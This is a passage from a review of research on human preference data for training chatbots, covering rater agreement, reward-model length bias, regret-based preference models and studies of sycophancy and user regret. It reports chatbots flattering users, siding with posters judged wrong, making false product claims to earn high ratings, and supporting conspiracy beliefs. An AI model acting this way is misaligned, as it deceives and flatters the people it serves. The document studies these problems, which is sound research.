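In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five raters usually compared each pair of responses on a six-step scale with no middle option, though they could also reject both responses as invalid. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.489. On this measure, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more than small ones.

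The team then kept only the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped pairs where even these were far apart. Agreement rose to 0.843, and to 0.878 after the team also dropped pairs with an average answer near zero. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign of reliable data, but selecting answers that agree is bound to increase agreement, and it may also remove people with unusual preferences.

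The raters also scored each response separately for helpfulness, and the differences between these scores matched their comparisons closely (correlation 0.90). In the experiments with bets, choosing and pricing agreed much less. But these raters scored both responses immediately before comparing them, so they may have made their comparisons fit the scores they had just given.

Raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger chatbots may have written more of the second responses, or that raters favour what they read last. Showing each pair in both orders would separate the two explanations.

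### Defending a choice they didn't make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons that Anthropic collected. Participants had to explain each choice after making it. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected.

Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked a response explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other response, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, for its "specific and accurate information". Explanations after unnoticed swaps were about as long as explanations of actual choices and took about as much time to write.

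The result makes written explanations weaker evidence of a person's values, because participants readily gave reasons for preferences they hadn't expressed. Wu argues that it also undermines the assumption that raters report stable preferences, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The explanation page showed only one response, so participants may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had chosen, and they could have had a reason for a choice they later forgot. Some explanations matched the response the participant had originally chosen.

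Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The dataset's own figure for agreement between researchers and raters is 63%. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. These figures come from different people and pairs of responses, so they don't show that raters have become less reliable. A team that compares many nearly equal responses should expect less agreement.

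### The pull of length

A reward model may learn from raters to give long responses high scores, but it can also develop this bias without their preferences. Wu trained reward models after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the labels. The correlation between a response's score and its length was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half the labels swapped, which leaves no preference to learn. The two coefficients may not be the same kind of correlation, so the size of the increase is uncertain. High scores for long responses are therefore weak evidence that raters prefer them.

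The usual accuracy test may not detect the problem. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, partly because random swaps bring majorities closer to 50% without reversing them. If 73% of people prefer A and 30% of the labels are swapped, A still wins 59% of the recorded comparisons, but the score gap shrinks from about 1 to 0.37.

A developer could measure how much raters themselves like length by showing them pairs of responses with the same content, one wordier than the other. The same method would work for headings and bullet points.

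### Judging results or judging decisions

Even a careful rater has to decide what to compare. The problem is clearest when people watch behaviour unfold, as in Christiano and colleagues' robot clips. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip that collects more reward, called its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have predictable results,

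regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward anyone could still collect from that point.

Suppose a van on a grid loses 1 point for each step until it reaches its destination, and it starts five steps away, so V(start) is −5. In clip A it takes two steps towards the destination. It loses 2 points and ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In clip B it takes two steps in the wrong direction. It also loses 2 points but ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that half of people will pick A. If regret replaces reward in the logistic formula, the prediction rises to 98%.

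The two models can also favour opposite clips. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first car has collected more reward so far, but most people would probably say the second clip shows better driving.

Knox and colleagues tested the models on people playing a delivery game. They taught the players what each event was worth, including 50 points for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, then asked them to compare short clips. The final dataset had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. Regret predicted the choices best, but not very well, since a model that gave the chosen clip a 57% chance every time would also get a loss of 0.57. Among pairs of clips with the same difference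 in partial return, players still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position, which is stronger evidence that they looked beyond the rewards in the clip.

The choice of preference model affects what a program learns. Adding the same number to every score is harmless when a chatbot gives a single response, but it can teach a program the wrong goal in a game that ends when the van arrives. If each step earns 1 point instead of losing 1, clips A and B still have equal partial returns, as do any other two clips of equal length that had equal returns before, but the van now does best by never arriving. A program can't distinguish these goals using comparisons based on partial return, but it can using comparisons based on regret, because the best route changes.

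The researchers gave the players a goal, so the experiment shows how they turned that goal into comparisons, not what they wanted. Similarly, a rater who wants a user to recover from an illness could reward either advice that happened to work or advice that was sensible given what the chatbot knew.

### Teaching raters what to compare

If people don't answer as a preference model assumes, a developer can change the model or try to change the answers. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compares six ways of collecting ratings and rankings from 360 people. It argues that measuring preferences is first a problem of interface design and then one of modelling. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025) tried three ways of changing the answers, again using the delivery game.

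First, the researchers showed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. This is possible only when researchers already know the true rewards. Second, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and had them practise using it. Third, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage answers based on partial return, and which path reflected better decision-making to encourage answers based on regret.

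| Intervention | People per group | Effect on answers: partial return | Effect on answers: regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39–43 | Clear shift (p < 0.01) | Clear shift (p < 0.01) |
| Training | 10 | Clear shift (p < 0.01) | Clear shift (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Clear shift (p < 0.01) | No meaningful shift |
| Changing the question | 9 | Small shift (p < 0.05) | Small shift, not significant |

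Trouble concentrating may help explain the failure in the different game, since people who had learned to calculate regret reported more of it than those who had learned partial return. The untrained group's answers were also already fairly close to regret, which left less room for improvement.

A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked which path people would prefer to start with, hoping to make them consider how well the van ended up. Instead, the question moved answers significantly towards regret, which measures the quality of the decision. Wording clearly affects answers, but its effects are hard to predict. The groups were small, and ten people supplied about 500 of the labels. The statistical tests seem to treat each label as independent, so the p-values probably overstate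 the certainty of the results.

Chatbot developers usually treat a whole response as a single step, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this largely removes the difference between the models. The difference should matter more when raters judge long conversations or an AI agent working through a task.

### What raters believe about the machine

Raters also have beliefs about what the system they are training can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver and worse for a clumsy one.

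Two raters who want the same thing can give opposite labels if they disagree about how likely the car is to drive well. Suppose both value the safe road at 0, and the cliff road at 10 if the car drives well and −10 if it doesn't. A rater who thinks the car has an 80% chance of driving well expects a value of 6 from the cliff road and picks it. A rater who puts the chance at 40% expects −2 and picks the safe road.

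To test whether beliefs have this effect, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a simulated car driving safely and another group a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. After exclusions, each group had 46 people, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

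People who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than people who had seen the safe driving (p = 0.015). In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crashes was more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The crash video may also have worked by making people think about safety, without changing what they expected of this particular car.

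Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's limitations. In their simulation of a program crossing a grid near a cliff, accurate beliefs about how often the program erred helped when it was fairly unreliable. When it moved at random half the time, labels that assumed the right amount of error led to an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for labels that assumed perfect control. But when it moved at random only 10% of the time, labels that assumed perfect control led to the higher average, 3.1 compared with 1.5.

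Chatbot raters may take into account how much they trust the chatbot. Someone who trusts its medical knowledge might prefer a response with a specific dose, while someone who doesn't might prefer one that sends the user to a pharmacist. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who thought their answers would train an AI system overrode their own judgement to teach it particular norms. A label can therefore record what someone thinks the system should learn, even if they would choose differently for themselves.

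### A better instrument or a different question

Whether training raters improves the measurement depends on what the developer wants to measure. In the delivery game, the researchers had set the rewards themselves, so they could check whether a program learned them correctly from people's answers. Teaching people to use regret helped the program learn those rewards. Teaching them to use partial return made their answers fit the assumed model better, but the program learned worse rewards from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what partial return can identify. Labels that fit a model more closely are therefore not always better evidence of what people were trying to achieve.

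The interventions can also change what people report without changing what they want. Someone who sees a stranger win the lottery can think that winning was a good outcome but buying the ticket was a bad decision. They will sincerely give different answers depending on which they are asked about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of judgement, since judgements of outcomes show that winning is better than losing, and judgements of decisions show that the ticket wasn't worth buying.

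A company that trains people to rate chatbot responses has no list of true rewards to check their labels against. If it gives raters a pharmacist's notes and they start to notice dangerous doses, other pharmacists can confirm that the labels have improved. If it trains raters to pick shorter responses, they will probably agree with each other more often, but their labels will then reflect the company's standard, and their own taste may not have changed.

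## What users prefer at once and what they endorse later

A woman cancels dinner with a friend at the last minute for the third time, and the friend stops answering her messages. She asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong, and it offers two responses. Response A says she was right to put herself first. Response B says her friend probably feels unimportant and an apology would help. She picks A. Unlike a paid rater, she has to live with the consequences, and a month later she may wish she had picked B.

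It is tempting to conclude that she never really wanted A, but at least four explanations fit her pick:

- She was akratic. She judged that B was better for her and freely picked A anyway.
- She was ignorant of the consequences. She judged A better because she didn't know it would help to end the friendship.
- Her preference has changed. She wanted A at the time, with her eyes open, and now wants something else.
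- Her preference is settled. She knows what A led to and would pick it again, though researchers may think she chose badly.

Several recent studies compare people's immediate verdicts with later effects, and they differ in which of these explanations they support.

### Flattery and apologies

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with, flatters or validates its users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

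Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from such a post, and read a response that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to the critical one. They also rated its responses about half a point higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received affirming responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

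These results are mostly ratings, although the letters are a form of behaviour. No participant chose between two responses, so the experiments compare the opinions of two groups. A person who saw both responses side by side might have noticed what the affirming one left out.

Ignorance explains the ratings better than akrasia (acting against one's own judgement) does. Participants thought the affirming responses were better, and often called the chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". Cheng and colleagues found that these responses were less likely to consider the other person's perspective, so participants may not have realised what they were missing. But nobody later told them what harm had come from not apologising, so the experiments can't show that they would have changed their minds. In the conversations about real conflicts, nobody could check who was right, and some participants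 may have had nothing to apologise for.

The experiments also had no neutral response, so people may have been penalizing criticism as well as rewarding flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) gives some support for this. On five-point scales, participants rated an objective chatbot lower than an ordinary one, by about 0.8 points for respect and about 0.5 points for trust. The ordinary chatbot's ratings didn't differ significantly from those of two sycophantic versions.

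### Picking one of three chatbots

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 participants to discuss a personal situation briefly with each of three unlabelled chatbots, then pick the one they would most want to continue talking to. One chatbot affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The affirming chatbot got 273 votes (54.6%). The reported test statistic implies that the other two got 125 (25.0%) and 102 (20.4%).

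If the odds of choosing one chatbot over another don't depend on the third, as Luce's axiom requires, participants would choose the affirming style over the runner-up in 69% of pairwise comparisons. As with the career advice, training could then make a chatbot use the affirming style almost every time, even though 45% of participants picked another style.

People who picked the affirming chatbot were especially likely to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging one to say it was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how often they said their pick gave the most useful advice.

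This is good evidence of what people wanted to do next, but not of akrasia. The question was about what they wanted, not which chatbot they judged best overall. Someone who thought the challenging chatbot gave better advice might reasonably have cared more about feeling understood that evening.

People may discover only through experience that they like being understood by a chatbot, much as Plott thought people discover their preferences through practice. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 228 people rated the kinds of support they wanted when discussing a problem. Those rating a conversation with someone close to them wanted emotional support much more than those rating one with AI. These were not the people who had tried the three chatbots.

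### Three weeks of being agreed with

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the three chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal topics, which the researchers chose because uncritical support on them could do some harm. By the end, people with the affirming chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but they didn't spend less time with others.

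The difference in satisfaction is small, and it comes from ratings the researchers had planned as exploratory. A plausible reason is that the affirming chatbot set a higher standard. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, while the gap for those who used the affirming chatbot was 0.13 points.

Another possible reason is that the affirming chatbot turned people against their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 1,099 more people and found that one conversation with it didn't make them blame the other person more than one with a neutral chatbot did. This result is slightly at odds with the experiments on apologies. Part of the effect in those experiments may have come from the critical chatbot making people more willing to apologise, although the two teams measured different things.

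The 500 people who picked a chatbot probably didn't know about this decline, since they hadn't been through the three weeks and hardly anyone would notice a drop of 0.19 points on their own. They might still have picked the same one if they had known, because someone could think that feeling understood is worth enjoying time with friends slightly less.

### When experience changes the choice

People's preferences may also change after they try an option. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather talk about a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other. After a five-minute conversation, participants chose which kind of partner they would want next time.

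| Partner they got | Chose AI before the conversation | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Shi and colleagues emphasise the difference between 70.1% and 45.5%, and conclude that talking to AI makes people more likely to choose it again. Because people were assigned at random, the conversation very probably affected their choice. But the counts of what people chose beforehand, which give the first column of percentages, suggest that most of the difference came from the conversations with strangers. The share choosing AI rose by about two points among people who talked to a chatbot and fell by about 17 among those who talked to a person. These changes are approximate because the questions before and after weren't quite the same.

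The most likely reason is that people learned something. Those who talked to a stranger found the stranger much less judgemental than they had expected, and those who talked to a chatbot found it more supportive. Someone who avoids strangers only because she fears their judgement will choose differently once she learns that they don't judge her, even though her underlying desire is the same. These experiments therefore support the view that people were missing information at least as well as the view that their fundamental desires changed.

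In a longer study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who said they would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people told to discuss personal topics and by 9.5 points among those free to discuss anything, but fell slightly among those told to discuss impersonal ones. The change therefore depended on what people discussed, not just on the passing of a month. Again, participants may have updated their beliefs about AI or come to want different things. Both parts of the research recorded only stated choices, not whom participants later turned to.

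Wanting can also increase as enjoyment declines. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that people grew more attached to a chatbot steered to seek a relationship with them, even as its appeal declined. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people rated their dependence on AI at 6.01 at first and 6.87 more than a year later, while their motivation to use it and their positive attitudes towards it fell. This pattern resembles Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking, but it also has innocent explanations. Novelty fades even in good friendships, and people can depend on a useful tool, such as a calculator, without being fond of it.

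### Rating the same advice twice

The clearest evidence of ignorance comes from people who rated the same conversation before and after they knew how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 200 people to shop in a simulated online store. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot about the products because the store hid their features. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

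Half the participants got a chatbot trained on feedback given right after a conversation, and the other half got one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome.

| Result | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

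The value of a decision was 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the person paid. Someone who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $800 scored 0.8.

A chatbot can earn a high immediate rating by helping people choose well or by making them expect too much. Suppose a television is worth 1 to a buyer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. A chatbot falsely says that the cheapest one has 8K, and the buyer is 95% sure of it. The buyer expects a value of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, but the true value is −1. Liang and colleagues found that training on immediate feedback led to false claims like this. If buyers instead give feedback after the outcome, raising their expectations no longer helps the chatbot, because they don't have to guess the value.

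People gave the ratings and decided whether to return products, but an AI judge made the pairwise comparisons used in training, so those comparisons aren't direct evidence of how human raters would choose. The human results are still strong evidence that the first ratings reflected ignorance, because people rated the same conversation both times and only their information had changed. The researchers could check whether participants got what they wanted because they had told them what to want, but there is no equivalent check on whether the woman should have apologised to her friend.

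### Thumbs, clicks and coins

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the clicks had probably amplified the problem, but also named changes to memory and fresher data as possible contributors. The account gives no figures separating the effects of these changes.

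A thumbs-up is a rating of a single response. OpenAI also tested the update on a small number of users, looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices between responses and how they used ChatGPT, and the results looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users seemed to like it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

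That diagnosis suggests users would have liked the model less over time. It may be right, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't confirm it, because a click doesn't record what a user thought best or how they felt a week later. OpenAI decided the model was worse. Some users who clicked thumbs-up may have agreed, and others may have been sorry to lose it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for similar problems, including cases where the chatbot might give someone false beliefs, make their value judgements for them or take over decisions they would normally base on their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms got a higher share of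 thumbs-up than average.

In about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, often to partners or relatives, and many soon regretted it. "It wasn't me", one wrote. But in about 50 other cases, people came to believe conspiracy theories or other false stories that Claude had supported, and most of them kept believing them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may partly reflect a robust desire to defer to AI, which would be a settled preference.

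*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compares what people do in a news feed with what they say they want from one. American social media users aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react to them naturally. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them significantly more.

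Engagement is behaviour and the coins are a stated preference, so a gap between them looks like the two-selves model of a party guest and a bowl of chips. The study can't show how common such gaps are, because Kim and colleagues screened out anyone without one and the final sample was only 20 people. They also told people to react instinctively against a clock, so someone who tapped on a conspiracy theory may not have judged anything, and may just have wanted to see what it claimed. One participant complained that liking a single conspiracy post had brought a flood of them.

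### Users who turn flattery down, and users who defend it

People don't always want more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions on matters such as investments, forecasts and sharing money. Before deciding, some talked to an ordinary chatbot and others to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. When their answer could affect which chatbot they got, they were also slightly less willing to use it again.

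The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet on average it moved people's decisions away from their initial leanings, apparently because it also raised points they had missed. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be about as flattering as people like. Investment decisions are also less personal than a quarrel, so the result may not apply to someone who wants to hear that a friend was unreasonable.

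Pairwise data suggest something similar. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between chatbot responses, including votes from Chatbot Arena. The preferred responses were on average only somewhat more validating than the rejected ones, and ties were common. The biggest differences often occurred where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Labels that favour agreement therefore don't necessarily show a general taste for flattery.

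Some people notice that a chatbot flatters them and defend it anyway. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), some LGBTQ+ participants valued the chatbot's agreeable style because they had no comparable support from people, although others disliked having a "yes man". *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user, who claimed to work in mental wellness, praising ChatGPT for recognising how much courage it takes to seek help. These people gave reasons for wanting the flattery, so we can't assume they were weak-willed, though they may be wrong about its effects.

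### How to tell the explanations apart

None of these studies asked people, as they chose, which option they judged best for themselves overall. Akrasia, acting against one's own better judgement, could therefore have influenced some of the choices, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Later regret isn't enough to show akrasia, because someone who regrets a choice may only have learned more since. A developer would need to ask the woman who cancelled dinner two separate questions, which option she picks and which she judges best, then ask again after giving her more information and time.

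| Explanation | Her judgement when she picks A | Her pick once she knows the likely consequences | Her pick a month later, knowing the same things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrasia | B is better | May still be A | B if the temptation has passed |
| Ignorance | A is better | B | B |
| Changed preference | A is better | A | B |
| Settled preference | A is better | A | A |

Suppose 100 users prefer response A to response B in conversations about their own quarrels. If 15 say at the time that B would be better for them, those 15 may be acting against their own judgement. The developer then tells the other 85 what usually happens to people who get responses like A, and 30 switch to B, which suggests they had chosen A because they didn't know this. A month later, with no new information, another 10 have switched, which suggests their preferences changed. The remaining 45 seem to have a settled preference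 for A. These numbers are invented, but a company that asks users to compare responses could collect real ones.

The question has to be worded so that the user gives her own verdict, taking into account everything that matters to her. "Which response gives better advice?" is unsuitable, because she can think B gives better advice but judge that comfort matters more that night. "Which should you get?" is also risky, because she may report what her mother would say. She must also be free to pick B, and understand that she will get whichever response she picks.

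Asking users for a judgement can change their choice, because someone who has just said that B is better may pick B to seem consistent. To test for this, the developer could ask half the users for their judgement first and the other half for their pick first. If fewer people in the first group pick A, the question probably influenced them.

Temptation can also change the judgement itself, as Holton observed. To detect this, the developer would have to ask the woman when she is calm what kind of response she would want after a quarrel. The developer could also offer a setting that makes the chatbot challenge her. If she turns the setting on when calm and off during a quarrel, while admitting that she ought to leave it on, that is much better evidence of akrasia than a thumbs-up she later regrets. If she turns it off without admitting this, she may just have changed her mind.

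A lack of regret doesn't prove that a preference is settled either. Most people whose false beliefs Claude had supported had no regrets, because they still held those beliefs. The comparison a month later works only if the person knows what happened, and for most personal advice nobody knows what the other response would have led to. The developer can only describe average effects, such as the small drop in social satisfaction after three weeks.

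Some users will hear all this and still pick A. Researchers who think these users shouldn't get A then need a reason other than the users' own mistakes. In the case of the cancelled dinner, the obvious reason is the friend, who is still waiting for an apology and wasn't asked to compare the two responses.

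## From preferences to values

Some users still prefer the flattering response when they know the likely consequences and have had a month to think. Even such a settled preference doesn't show what they value, because people can prefer the same thing for different reasons.

### The same labels for different reasons

Someone asks a chatbot whether a car with 140,000 miles on it is worth $4,000. Response A says in two sentences that it depends on the service history, which the chatbot hasn't seen. Response B takes five paragraphs and cites a reliability survey that doesn't exist. Two raters both pick A, Nadia because the survey in B is fake and Tom because A is short. They agree again on a question about a boiler, where the honest answer is also the shorter one. On a third question, about a washing machine, the honest answer is long and the short one cites a repair record that doesn't exist,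 so Nadia picks the honest answer and Tom picks the short one.

Suppose each rater scores a response as

score = h × honesty + b × brevity

where honesty and brevity are 1 if the response has that quality and 0 if it doesn't, and h and b are the weights the rater gives them. For Nadia, h is 2 and b is 0. For Tom, h is 0 and b is 2. In the pairs about the car and the boiler, one response has both qualities and the other has neither, so the gap between the scores is h + b. This is 2 for both raters, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that each will pick the short, honest answer 88% of the time. However many labels of this kind a developer collects, they show only the sum of the weights. A reward model trained on them might reward brevity alone, and a chatbot trained with it could learn to tell short lies.

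For the washing machine, the gap in favour of the honest answer is h − b. Nadia should pick that answer 88% of the time and Tom 12%. Once the developer knows both the sum and the difference, it can work out each rater's weights, as long as it keeps their labels separate. If it pools labels from equal numbers of people like Nadia and people like Tom, the labels for the washing machine pair split evenly, and the best fit gives each quality a weight of 1, which is wrong for every rater.

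More comparisons can also help explain why Nadia cares about honesty. She may think it is wrong to deceive people, or she may just hate losing money on bad advice. A pair in which the invented detail loses nobody any money could separate these explanations, but the developer has to think of both before it can write the pair. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) points out that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so choosing which ones to ask about already relies on some idea of what people value. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, one has to know that it might show in a choice between telling the truth and being kind.

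Comparisons between answers also can't show what Tom thinks of his own taste. He could make exactly the same choices whether he believes long answers aren't worth his time or regards his impatience as a fault.

### Desires a person stands behind

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about their desires. If Tom wants a short answer and also wants an accurate one, he has two first-order desires. If he also wants the desire for accuracy to be the one that moves him to act, he has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. On Frankfurt's view, Tom then identifies with his desire for accuracy, even when he acts on his desire for a short answer instead.

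In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objects that a second-order volition is just another desire. Adding it to Tom's conflict gives him another competing desire, without explaining why this one should count as what he himself wants. He might not care which of his second-order desires wins, and a third-order desire would raise the same problem. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire, but Watson thinks stopping there is arbitrary. According to the philosopher Scanlon, Frankfurt asks in his later articles whether people identify wholeheartedly with some of their higher-order desires.

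Watson holds that valuing and desiring are separate sources of motivation. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, but he sees nothing good in doing so. A person's values are the principles and ends that they would describe, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as "definitive of the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". The difference lies in why someone wants something, not in what they want. A person may want to eat because they are hungry, because they enjoy eating or because they want to be well nourished.

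This makes values hard to find in comparison labels. Watson concedes that it isn't easy to tell valuing from desiring by watching behaviour, because valuing something partly consists in wanting it. Like Holton, he warns that desire can temporarily distort judgement, so asking people what they value while this is happening may not reveal their values either.

*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that Watson doesn't explain why the principles a person calmly describes should take precedence over their desires. Unless we have reasons to think those principles rational, Watson has only moved Frankfurt's regress from desires to values. This is a serious problem for a theory of free action. It matters less to a developer who only wants to know what Tom values, but it matters again if the developer wants to follow Tom's values against his wishes.

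In *Dispositional theories of value*, the philosopher David Lewis (2009, first published 1989) proposes that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He suggests that to value something is to desire to desire it. The developer can therefore ask whether Tom wishes he wanted thorough answers. If he does, then on this account he values thoroughness, even if he never picks a thorough answer.

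An example from Frankfurt, retold by Watson, is a problem for this proposal. A man who is curious about addiction wants to feel a craving for heroin but doesn't want to act on it. He desires to desire heroin, yet it would be odd to say that he values it. A defender of Lewis could say that wanting a desire counts as valuing only when people want the desire for its own sake, and not to satisfy their curiosity. But to apply that rule, the developer would have to find out why the man wants the craving, which is another question about his reasons.

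Frankfurt, Watson and Lewis disagree about what Tom's attitude to his impatience would have to be, but on each of their accounts the developer has to know something about that attitude. The developer could ask Tom whether he would rather be someone who enjoys long answers, but few rating tasks include such a question.

### Values first, preferences second

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI developers. They call the dominant approach preferentist and describe it as a cluster of four theses:

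- People act more or less as if they were trying to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

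Their main argument against treating preferences as basic is that people construct them from values and reasons. The word "better" describes very little about an answer, but words such as "honest", "funny" and "healthy" describe a thing as well as praising it. Philosophers call the ideas behind these words thick concepts. Applying one can take a lot of thought. To judge whether an answer is helpful, for instance, Nadia has to work out what the user was trying to do and whether the answer would help them do it.

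Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest modelling a decision in three stages. In their model, Nadia evaluates the answers about the washing machine for honesty and brevity, decides how much each quality matters here, and then picks. The researchers accept that people often skip stages out of habit, and that some options may be incommensurable. The label records only the pick, so a reward model can easily generalise wrongly from it. If it learned only that Nadia dislikes invented surveys, it might give a short story a low score for containing one.

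This argument is good for unfamiliar cases but weaker for familiar ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a single reward can work well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or solving maths homework, where people usually know how to trade one quality against another.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common the preferentist approach is. Of the 94 papers they read on aligning AI with human values, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 90% treated values as measurable. These figures probably exaggerate how common the approach is across the field, because they sampled papers that cite four well-known works on alignment, including Christiano and colleagues' work on simulated robots and Atari games and Ouyang and colleagues' on InstructGPT, which both train systems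 on human comparisons. The readers who classified the papers also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. Still, the review is decent evidence that researchers who build on RLHF often move from "preference" to "value" without an argument.

### Norms for a role

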